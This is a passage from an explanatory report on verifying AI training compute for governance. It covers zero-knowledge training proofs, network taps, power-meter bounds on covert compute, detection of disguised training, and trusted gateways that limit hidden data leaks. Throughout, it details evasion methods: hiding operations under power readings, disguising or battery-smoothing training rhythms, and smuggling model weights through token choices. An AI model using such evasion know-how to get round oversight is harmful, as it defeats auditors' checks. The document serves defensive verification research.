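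The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. These are large gaps, since many leading models use a mixture of experts and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determine which parameters are used, so the specification can't fix every operation in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model's own output becomes training data, and the proof would have to cover how the model produced it.

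Hardware faults could lead to false accusations. Chips make silent errors about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, according to research that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. At that rate, the training of Llama 3.1 405B may have included roughly 300 to 3,000 errors. An honest developer who repeated an affected step would get a different result and fail the check. If the auditor tested 1% of the steps, this could happen 3 to 30 times. No one has yet found a reliable way to distinguish these errors from cheating.

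### A chain with one false step

Much of the improvement on the 5 × 10⁵ estimate comes from checking samples instead of everything. Sampling works well against widespread fraud. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 4 in 100,000. But 1,000 full-step proofs would cost about $14 million, on top of the 2–10%. The 0.33% in the table covers only ten full-step proofs and 10,600 narrower ones. The ten full-step proofs alone would miss the same fraud 90% of the time, though the narrower ones would improve the chance of catching it.

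A single false step is much harder to find. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps, the chance of including it is 1%. And one false step could hide a large amount of compute. Suppose a developer secretly spends 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model, ten times the amount it plans to declare. It also trains a decoy of the same shape and records every step honestly up to step 60,000. At that step it swaps in the secret model's weights, then continues with 40,000 more honest steps. The final model benefits from all the secret training, but the running count includes only 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

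Choi and colleagues simulated this fraud by joining two runs. They could detect the jump in the weights because they could see the snapshots. In a zero-knowledge scheme, the auditor can't see the weights and would need a further proof of how far they moved at each step.

The developer could close this gap by proving every step. At about $14,000 per step, proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The proof would still only sample the values within each step. Cheaper proofs may eventually make this affordable.

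### Why the proof needs a network tap

Without a tap, all the evidence comes from the developer, including the hashes, the stored weights and the answers to challenges. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer could then invent consistent records of computing that never took place. It could also carry out the declared run on other machines, or at another time, while the data centre under inspection trained something else. Even a valid proof would not show what the chips in that data centre did.

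The tap ties the records to a particular cluster. When the auditor selects a value that one server sent to another, the developer must show that the same value appears at the right place in the recorded message. The developer can't change that record if the auditor controls the tap. The formal security analysis does not cover a tap that colludes with the developer.

The tap also helps to catch four ways of understating the compute of a declared run:

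- If the model is wider than declared, its weights do not fit the shapes in the specification, and checking a single weight can reveal this.
- If the model has more layers, the recorded gradients don't match the specification, and the servers exchange more data.
- If the developer trains on α times the declared data, Q random checks miss the extra data with probability α^−Q. Seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of detecting twice the declared amount, but 10% extra takes 49.
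- If the run has more steps than declared, the tap records more exchanges between servers than the chain has entries.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these tests would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The tests can detect undeclared work only if it is part of the recorded run and shows up in the run's data, weights or traffic between servers. A developer could avoid detection by doing the extra work separately.

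### Work outside the proven run

Even a proof of every training step from the starting weights to the final ones would cover only the operations in those steps. A developer can prove that 4 × 10²³ FLOP were enough to turn the starting weights into the final ones and still have used far more to make the model.

| Undeclared work | Would a complete proof of the run reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Earlier training of the starting weights | No, unless the proof also shows that the starting weights were random |
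| Further training after the last recorded step | Only if the auditor can compare the model in use with the final commitment |
| Other models, or abandoned attempts at the same one | No |
| Generating and selecting synthetic data | No, because the commitment covers only the finished dataset |

The genesis proof shows that training began from the declared weights, but those weights could already have been trained for months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' main security result doesn't cover where the weights came from. Choi and colleagues propose a dataset hash that would help, since it forces the developer to start from random weights that anyone can recompute. A zero-knowledge version would have to prove that calculation too.

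Further training is easy to detect if the developer releases the model, because anyone can hash the weights. If customers can only use the model over the internet, the auditor needs proof that the answers come from the committed weights. Systems for this exist, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite one that takes up to 15 minutes for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

How much the other gaps matter depends on the rule. Some abandoned runs would fall under the EU's exemption for exploratory research, but they would matter under a rule that limited all of a company's large-scale training.

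The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, and this can exceed the compute used for the training run itself. If a model with 70 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth, the generation takes 7 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. The developer could then have a valid proof that training on the remaining 500 billion tokens took 4 × 10²³ FLOP, although the EU's figure would be at least 1.1 × 10²⁴. The tap might not reveal the generation either. In BF16, the 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 140 GB and fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s, so each server could generate text with almost no traffic to the others.

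## How much can an outside electricity meter reveal about the computing done?

All computing uses electricity, including work that a network tap would miss, so an auditor could measure the power on the cable that feeds the chips. The sensor would be one that the operator's software can't reach, and auditors could add such sensors to existing data centres.

The readings might show how many operations the chips performed, or at least whether the chips were training a model.

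### One reading, many amounts of work

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, starts from a simple model of a chip's power use:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip uses even when it does no arithmetic. An auditor who knew the overhead and the energy per operation could calculate the number of operations by subtracting the overhead from the meter reading and dividing the result by the energy per operation. But the energy per operation varies, and the operator controls most of the factors that affect it.

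A chip uses energy when its transistors switch between 0 and 1. Multiplying 32-bit numbers involves more transistors than multiplying 8-bit numbers, and multiplying zeros switches fewer of them than multiplying ordinary data. Fetching data from more distant memory and running the chip at a higher voltage also take extra energy. The team measured three of these effects on an NVIDIA A100 by running matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The number of operations in each multiplication can be calculated from the size of the matrices.

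| What the operator can change | Ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate, not a measurement) |

The energy used per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules on 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules on 32-bit numbers (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The same energy reading could therefore come from amounts of work that differ by a factor of about 25. If the auditor can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation.

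At those rates, a declared run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP would use between 122 and 243 megawatt-hours on A100s. An honest run could use 243, so the auditor can't object to that reading. But an operator who did the declared work with 122 megawatt-hours could use the other 121 for covert work. An extra 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so 121 megawatt-hours would be enough for about 8.5 × 10²³ hidden operations, more than twice the declared number.

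The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from an experiment with ten-second windows. In each window, the chip did the same declared work, then a varying amount of hidden work, and then idled for the rest of the window. Each hidden 8-bit operation added an estimated 0.53 picojoules to the energy used, and 0.51 is the lower end of the statistical range. The figure is lower than 0.79 because the chip would have used its overhead power even without the hidden work.

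### The largest amount that could stay hidden

The team defines β as the largest amount of hidden compute that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of all the operations the chip could have performed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the chip could have done hidden work equal to half its capacity in that format without making the reading look suspicious.

Energy limits the covert work, and so does time. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. The energy limit is then

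energy limit = s × h + b

The first part comes from uncertainty about the energy per operation. It grows with *h*, because more declared work provides more cover:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

The second part, *b*, comes from uncertainty about the overhead. An A100 with no work to do drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. With an allowance of 5% for measurement error, this range is 41.2 watts wide. The auditor has to accept the top of the range, so an operator who keeps the overhead at the bottom can use the difference for covert work. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives

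b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

Covert work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

time limit = γ × (1 − h)

Here γ is the speed of the covert operations relative to the declared ones. It equals 2 because an A100 handles the covert 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones, which is also why β can be greater than 1. For any declared share, β is the smaller of the two limits.

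| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The operator chooses *h*, so the auditor has to assume the worst case. This occurs where the limits are equal, at h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ) ≈ 0.42. Substituting this value into either limit gives

β* = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ) = 2 × 2.40 ÷ 4.14 ≈ 1.16

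In one day, an A100 could perform up to 2.7 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations. If the operator declared 1.1 × 10¹⁹ of them, the meter reading could not exclude another 3.1 × 10¹⁹.

When the declared share is above 42%, the time limit is the lower of the two, and the auditor can calculate it without a meter from the declaration and the chip's published speed. For a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, which had a utilisation of 38% to 43%, an energy reading would add little to what an auditor could already work out from the number of chips.

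The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit. It assumes that the operator can do both the declared and the covert work with as little electricity as possible, and keep the overhead at its lowest, all in the same window. It also relies on published speeds, which are optimistic. With the speeds that the team's own programs reached, the limit is 0.91.

To find out how much computing an operator could hide, the team prepared pairs of runs that used the same amount of energy. One run did only the declared work, using energy inefficiently. The other did the same work more efficiently and used the saved energy for covert operations. In the most successful pair, the declared work took up 0.216 of the chip's capacity and the covert work 0.41, and the energy reading still passed the auditor's test. The true worst case on this chip is therefore at least 0.41 and, if the measured ranges are wide enough, at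 most 1.16.

The hidden operations in that test used 0.54 picojoules each, about as little as multiplying zeros. Multiplying zeros doesn't train a model, and useful work takes more energy. The test therefore shows that an operator can hide operations from the meter, but not that it can hide useful training that takes up 41% of a chip's capacity.

### Conditions that lower the bound

The auditor can reduce β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the covert work. Each row in this table adds a condition to those in the rows above it.

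| Condition | β* | Can an auditor meet it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 | Only with a separate check of the declared work |
| The auditor knows the clock speed and where the chip kept its data | Not calculated | No |
| The auditor measures the energy cost of the declared work by re-executing it | 0.34 | Not to this level, without the clock speed |
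| Covert operations cost as much energy as those in a real AI model | 0.071 | This is an assumption about the operator |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | This is also an assumption |

Re-execution helps because the auditor no longer has to allow for any energy use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The remaining uncertainty is the difference between the auditor's chips and the operator's, which the team assumes to be 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which supports this assumption for chips of the same model. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

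The auditor must also re-run the work at the clock speed the operator used. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the range of voltages could change the energy per operation by half. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1, so re-execution achieves almost nothing. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the auditor can trust, the facility could lock the speed, or an antenna beside the rack might detect the speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None of these methods is ready, so no auditor can yet reach 0.34, 0.071 or 0.059.

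The fall to 0.071 depends on what the covert work is. The team ran part of a real language model on real text and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times the earlier minimum. They tested only two configurations, and other useful work might use less energy per operation. The last step, to 0.059, comes from ruling out the low overhead of a cold chip, since a chip working throughout the window can't be cold.

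Even a share of 0.059 would allow a lot of covert computing in a large data centre. The 2,000 H100s in the ledger example could perform about 5.1 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in 30 days. If the same share applied to them, the auditor could not rule out 3 × 10²³ covert operations, equal to three-quarters of the declared run.

That calculation is only an illustration, because all the measurements come from A100s and there is no bound for a whole facility. An operator with thousands of chips can choose how to spread the declared work among them and which number formats to use, and the team leaves open how these choices would change the result.

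The experiments also took their readings from an energy counter inside the chip rather than an outside meter. The team trusted this counter for laboratory purposes, but NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for it on the A100. An outside meter would also register cooling and voltage conversion losses, which would widen the range of possible overheads. The team couldn't control the clock speed, so an operator who can vary it might have more room than the 1.16 figure allows.

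The position of the meter matters too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that a few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but the auditor would have to estimate and subtract the power used by fans, network equipment and ordinary processors. Measuring each AI chip separately would avoid this, but could require a new component between every chip and its power supply.

### Recognising the kind of work

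Frequent meter readings show how a chip's power use rises and falls over time, which a total in megawatt-hours does not. Training has a different pattern from other work, so these readings could help when an operator declares that its chips only do inference (running finished models to answer users' requests). The auditor then needs to know only whether any training took place.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested this on one NVIDIA H200 chip. They clamped a loop-shaped sensor around its power cables and recorded the current ten million times a second, in five-second stretches. The sensor registers changes in the current but not its steady level, so it can't measure total energy.

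The test used 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering training and inference with 17 language models, plus 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A program classified each recording as training, inference or non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time for models that were not among its examples.

The end of a training step is especially easy to recognise. The chip updates the weights, which it doesn't do during inference, and its power use drops briefly, probably because it spends much of this time waiting for memory.

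Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training, bringing the total to 1,610. The four disguises slowed the training down, split up the updates or mixed the training with inference. Each time, they gave the program examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48–88% under the other, which combined inference with a light form of training that adjusts few parameters. An extra rule for detecting the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. But they added that rule to deal with this disguise, so the result doesn't show how well the program would detect training under a disguise that nobody has anticipated.

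Disguises also have a cost. These four reduced the speed of training by 28% to 69%.

One chip produces 17,280 five-second recordings a day, so an accuracy of 97% would still mean about 500 mistakes. An auditor would therefore have to combine many recordings before accusing anybody.

The program may also work less well on other setups. Two versions performed poorly on recordings another researcher made with the same type of chip but a different setup. One version labelled every recording of a model reading users' prompts as training. The other made that mistake 2.4% of the time, but missed all the training in a run that shared the chip with inference.

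### Comparing the current with a reference recording

These tests come from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which takes a different approach. The auditor records the chip while it does the declared work, rather than collecting examples of forbidden work, and later looks for anything that differs from this recording. The auditor therefore doesn't have to predict how an operator might disguise training.

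Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. On the test day, the chip switched between inference and 192 training episodes, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The recording cut off four episodes. The monitoring program detected the other 188, usually about three seconds after the first training step began.

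It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. With so little data, the true rate during text generation could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

The method depends on its reference recordings. Kimpson used some of them to fit the program, which scores each five-second stretch by how unusual it looks, and others to set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of the declared work exceeds.

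Leaving some of the declared work out of the reference can cause an obvious failure. When neither part of the reference included an idle chip, the program raised an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. An auditor would notice this and fix the reference.

Other mistakes are much harder to notice. When Kimpson left idle recordings out of the first part but kept them in the second, the recordings looked so unusual that they pushed up the threshold. The program then missed all 188 training episodes, but it appeared to be working perfectly because it raised no false alarms.

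An operator could cause a similar failure by training a model while the auditor records the reference. If training makes up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the threshold rises to the level of the training. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to 340 stretches of declared work, the program stopped detecting the hidden run that most resembled inference, and again raised no alarms on declared work.

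Auditors can test for such failures by running known training on the chip. Ordinary training would be enough to expose the mistake with the idle recordings, because with that mistake the program flagged only 0.17% of it. With the corrupted threshold, the program still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run, so the test also has to include training that resembles the declared work as closely as a cheater's would.

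Kimpson compares the reference recording to the template that inspectors would use to verify nuclear warheads. The inspectors would check the radiation from each warhead against that from a known one, but they would first need evidence that the known one was genuine. Similarly, for AI chips, someone the auditor trusts would have to make sure that no training took place during the recording.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something different from the declared work. The program also raised an alarm for non-AI computing and for training in which the chip discarded every update. The auditor would still have to investigate, and could not tell from the recording how many operations were involved.

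The experiment used a small model of 168 million parameters. A company that serves many models would need a reference covering all of them, and would need to extend it whenever it added a new kind of work. Recordings from a single day aren't enough, because a reference made from one short session flagged 29% of the same text generation on other days.

### Looking for training in a whole data centre

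*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a single meter for a whole site, because putting a sensor on every chip would be a large undertaking. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results. Power use falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm because requests arrive at different times.

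The rhythm changes when a chip overheats or the network slows down. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. In their simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

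Most ordinary electricity meters are far too slow for this, so the auditor would have to install a faster one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that about 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters that record data every 15 minutes or every hour.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only large variations in the amount of work per cycle were effective. The strongest version hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods. But a training run lasts for weeks, so evidence accumulates. After a day, the method had caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a 0.1% chance of flagging a site that did no undeclared training.

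The disguise also makes training less efficient. In a test with a small model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If the same overhead applied to large models, hiding a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

All these figures come from simulations, not from a real data centre. The training simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference simulation and could not compare it with real data. The method would miss training whose chips don't work in step. It could also mistake some innocent work for training, such as processing a large batch of requests, because it has a similar rhythm.

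A battery could also remove the rhythm from the meter's readings, without slowing the training, by charging during each exchange and discharging during each calculation. Data centres may install such batteries for legitimate reasons, because rapid swings in demand can disturb the grid. If there is a battery, the auditor would need a meter between it and the chips, or on the battery itself.

The method is most useful for a site that has declared no training. If the operator may train small models there, finding a rhythm doesn't reveal whether the run is small or large. The auditor would have to estimate its size from the total energy, with all the uncertainty in β.

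### Who controls the meter

An electricity meter is a small computer. Sensors measure the voltage and current, and a program converts the measurements into watts, averages them and stores the result. The program may contain errors, and anyone who controls it can change the figures. An auditor who uses a meter therefore still relies on software, but it doesn't have to be the operator's. Other people can also put their own meters on the same cable.

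The main difference between an outside meter and a chip's own power readings is that the auditor owns the meter. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent a chip's readings, or replay readings from permitted work while hidden work is running. To falsify the meter's readings, an operator would have to physically tamper with the meter or alter the electricity supply around it.

If only the auditor has a meter, everybody else has to trust the auditor. Two meters with different owners and different software would come closer to software independence. A fault in one program would then make the readings disagree, which people could see without examining either program.

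Real meters agree closely enough for this. Parshall compared two meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech. After using one week of data to correct for the steady difference between them, Parshall found that their readings in two other weeks agreed to about 0.02% of the load. The manufacturer rated each meter as accurate to within 0.5%. The result shows how consistently the meters follow changes in power, but it doesn't prove that their totals are correct, because the correction would also remove a constant error.

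Large commercial customers in the US often have meters that measure total energy with a rated error of 0.1% or 0.2%. By Parshall's estimates, an H100 uses about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 2,000 of them would use about 3.2 megawatts. A 0.2% error would be 6.4 kilowatts, or the consumption of four chips. Converting energy into operations adds far more uncertainty, which was a factor of two on the A100 even when the number format was known, so better meters would do little to reduce β.

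Readings from meters at different points in a building can also be checked against each other. The power entering the building must equal the total power on its branches, apart from small losses. If the provider in the ledger example ran 200 extra H100s on a branch without a meter, the reading at the entrance would exceed the sum of the branch readings by about 320 kilowatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar comparison, called "power accounting", between a site's actual power use and the amount its declared chips should need.

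These checks are more restricted than Scantegrity's, which anyone could repeat from published data. Nobody can measure past power use again, so the additional meters must be installed before any dispute. People without access to the cable have to trust that at least one meter owner is honest and that the meters don't share a fault.

The owners must also be independent of each other. A utility's meter is a good check on a private company, but a government that runs both the utility and the data centre could falsify both sets of readings. Parshall's analysis applies to the domestic case, where the inspecting authority can trust the readings from the grid and from customers' meters.

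Developers have their own reasons to distrust a meter. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which people used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and weights and to reconstruct users' text. A sensor that takes millions of readings a second could therefore be used for espionage. A meter that takes two readings a second for a whole site would probably reveal much less.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests ways to satisfy both sides. They could agree on a simple, open design for the meters. The operator could scan the meters for hidden functions and take apart a random sample, while the auditor could seal the meters in cases that would show signs of tampering. The meters would have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the stored data on site under the operator's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

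Even a perfect meter measures only the electricity that passes through it. An operator could power some chips through a hidden cable or from an unmetered backup generator. Inspectors would have to search for such connections, and could compare the meter readings with the capacity of the cooling system and the heat leaving the building.

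## Can data traffic be recorded without a device that one side must trust?

An auditor could also record the data entering and leaving the building with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap could capture both the data a training run takes in and the weights it produces. Unlike a power reading, this record can identify a particular piece of work.

Neither side has reason to trust the other's tap. The operator's tap could leave out traffic or invent it. The auditor's tap would sit inside the operator's building and read everything, including customers' messages and the model's weights, so the operator would worry about where that information went.

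A device that both sides trust could record the traffic, but it is very hard to build when the sides are rival governments. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The circuit layout stayed the same, and the change would have been hard to find even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an earlier paper by Cankaya and several colleagues, therefore proposes a gateway in which each side uses its own processors and monitors the other's.

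### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway. The gateway usually sits just inside the point where the data centre removes internet encryption, so it handles readable data. It hashes this data in batches and sends the auditor only the hashes. The auditor records when each hash arrives, and the operator keeps the data.

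Months later, the auditor can pick a hash and ask what produced it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, the small units in which networks send data, and each packet carries one token of an AI model's answer. If one customer's answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator looks up the hash in its index and sends both prompts and both answers to a separate verification facility. The facility runs the declared model on the prompts, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the result matches the recorded hash, the declared work explains that traffic.

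Random sampling keeps this work small: if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of including one.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a site with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate assumes a wasteful format of 200 bytes per token, so the real figure could be much lower.

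Very small batches would endanger customers' privacy. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the auditor could hash the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary one by one until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month, and they recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

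### Watching the other side's device

The auditor relies on the processor that computes the hashes, and the operator has to make sure that this processor sends out nothing else. The operator can check this with a passive optical splitter, which contains no chip and runs no program. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light crosses from one to the other and both carry the same signal. A splitter on the auditor's link gives the operator a copy of everything the auditor receives. The operator computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the hashes the auditor receives. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents the operator from interfering with the auditor's branch.

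Even a correct hash could carry a hidden message in its exact timing or in some property of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a second device, owned by the operator, that resends them on its own schedule. So that the auditor can check that this device doesn't change the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the auditor's processor for comparison.

The operator could also hide messages in ordinary traffic, because the computers at either end of an internet connection freely choose some of the numbers they send. Making these numbers predictable would prevent this but make the connections easier to hijack, so the gateway replaces them with random ones. Neither side can therefore be allowed to control the source of randomness.

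A joint coin flip solves this problem. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, then both reveal them. The gateway combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the operator picks 0110 and the auditor picks 1010, the result is 1100. The operator has to choose before seeing the auditor's number, so it can't steer the result. As long as at least one side chooses at random, the result is random. A side that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other side would notice.

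The coin flip needs no outside source or audience, unlike stock prices or public dice rolls. Both sides can also use splitters to check that the gateway inserted the agreed numbers.

### A nuclear precedent without electronics

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they must confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a method that avoids the problem by comparing warheads without measuring their secret features.

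Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using detectors in which neutrons create visible bubbles. A beam of neutrons shines through the warhead, and fewer bubbles form behind material that blocks it. Before the inspection, the warhead's owner privately preloads each detector with as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent from forming. If a detector would show 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way and 700 behind a genuine warhead, the owner preloads 500. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,200, and the inspector learns nothing about its design.

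The owner could cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake. The inspector therefore randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on a reference warhead known to be genuine. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Philippe and colleagues used aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. An object identical to the reference gave the expected flat result, and three of the four altered objects gave clearly different ones. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was harder to detect. There was a 1.3% chance that noise alone would produce such a result.

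The gateway can't reduce the need for trust as much as warhead inspection can, because it needs processors to hash the traffic. It also gets only one chance to record each packet, whereas inspectors can test a warhead again.

### How close is this to software independence?

Cankaya and colleagues say that the splitters place the "root of trust in physics". Each side still needs its own trusted processor, but neither has to trust the other's. Both must trust only simple optical components, which they can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory.

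This gives the auditor the independent record that the compute ledger lacked. If the operator's software later misreports the traffic, the data won't match the hashes. The auditor can also re-examine old records with better software, and an operator that has deleted the data fails the challenge.

This differs from Scantegrity mainly in who can check. Anyone can download and check Scantegrity's published data, but only the operator and the auditor can see the light in the gateway's fibres. If the two colluded, they could publish false hashes that outsiders could not detect. A third party could install its own splitter and processor, although each additional split weakens the signal.

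The verification facility also needs far more complicated software than the gateway, because it has to run AI models. Cankaya suggests placing three small clusters in the operator's building, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and no result could leave until their answers agreed. A fault in one cluster would show up as a disagreement unless the others shared it.

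However, a mismatched hash could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that cheats will be harder to deter if they can blame malfunctions, but that an agreement would soon collapse if the auditor treated every malfunction as cheating. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

### Secrets inside ordinary answers

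The gateway can't remove messages hidden in the answers. An AI model usually assigns probabilities to several possible next tokens and picks one at random. The auditor can repeat the choice with the same random numbers, but small rounding differences between chips can change the outcome when two tokens are nearly tied. An auditor who allows for this must sometimes accept more than one token, which leaves the operator some freedom to choose between them.

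Based on earlier research, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this freedom could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be

0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40,000,000 bits per second, or 40 Mbit/s

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so it could leave in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. The 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB and could leave in less than two days.

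This worst case assumes that every chip answers requests at full speed and that the operator controls all the answers. Chips this busy would have little time for covert training, so the training would have to happen earlier. Smaller sites would also leak less. At the same rate per chip, the 2,000 chips in the ledger example could leak at most 0.4 Mbit/s, so leaking 810 GB would take about six months.

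Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, because the auditor could then require one particular token. Cankaya and colleagues expect smaller leaks to remain. For example, they estimate that an operator could leak only about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures.

### Putting a limit on what remains unexplained

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes measuring this leftover freedom. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to the encrypted data. The auditor regularly picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden information.

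Information theory gives a simple way to measure this. If the permitted computation gives a token probability p, the token contains −log₂ p bits that the computation doesn't explain. Over many tokens, the average limits how much hidden information they can carry. For the same 200,000 chips:

| Typical probability of each token | Unexplained bits per token | Largest leak | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
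| 50% | 1 | 400 Mbit/s | 5.6 hours |
| 93.3% | 0.1 | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 0.58 Mbit/s | 160 days |

The auditor doesn't need to know whether an unexpected token came from rounding or from cheating, since both count towards the limit.

Somebody must still repeat the computation without exposing the operator's secrets, and the proposal offers three ways to do so:

- The operator repeats it on its own machines, inside an enclosure that the auditor controls.
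- The auditor repeats it on the auditor's machines, inside an enclosure that the operator controls.
- The operator provides a zero-knowledge proof.

With an enclosure, one side supplies the computer and the other controls what goes in and out. If the auditor supplies the computer, for example, it can read the operator's weights but can't send them anywhere. A zero-knowledge proof needs no enclosure, but it takes much more computing.

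Proving only a random sample of answers makes the amount of computation more manageable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's overview, considers a company with 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. One chip took a measured 803 seconds to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, so the company could prove about 11,000 answers a day with 100 chips. If no proof failed that day, this would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. That could still be nearly 5 million answers, but a company that needed weeks to smuggle out a model would have to pass a new random check every day.

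### Work that leaves no trace in the traffic

Both designs limit what can leave the data centre, but neither counts the operations inside it. Suppose a developer tries 1,024 training settings on the idle chips in the ledger example, then uses the best one for the declared run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Recording which setting was best takes only 10 bits, and even those may never need to leave the data centre.

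The results of extra training can also leave through the gateway in the declared model's finished weights, which the auditor expects to pass through it. Detecting the extra training would require re-executing the training run or checking a proof of it.

An operator could also overstate the compute its declared work needed. It could declare an inefficient program, run a faster one that gives the same answers, and use the time saved for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats checking a job's compute use as a separate task from checking its inputs and outputs.

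Cankaya and colleagues argue that after enough successful checks, the auditor can be confident that the chips had no time for hidden work. Their argument holds only if the declared work kept the chips busy, but the ledger example had many idle chip-hours.

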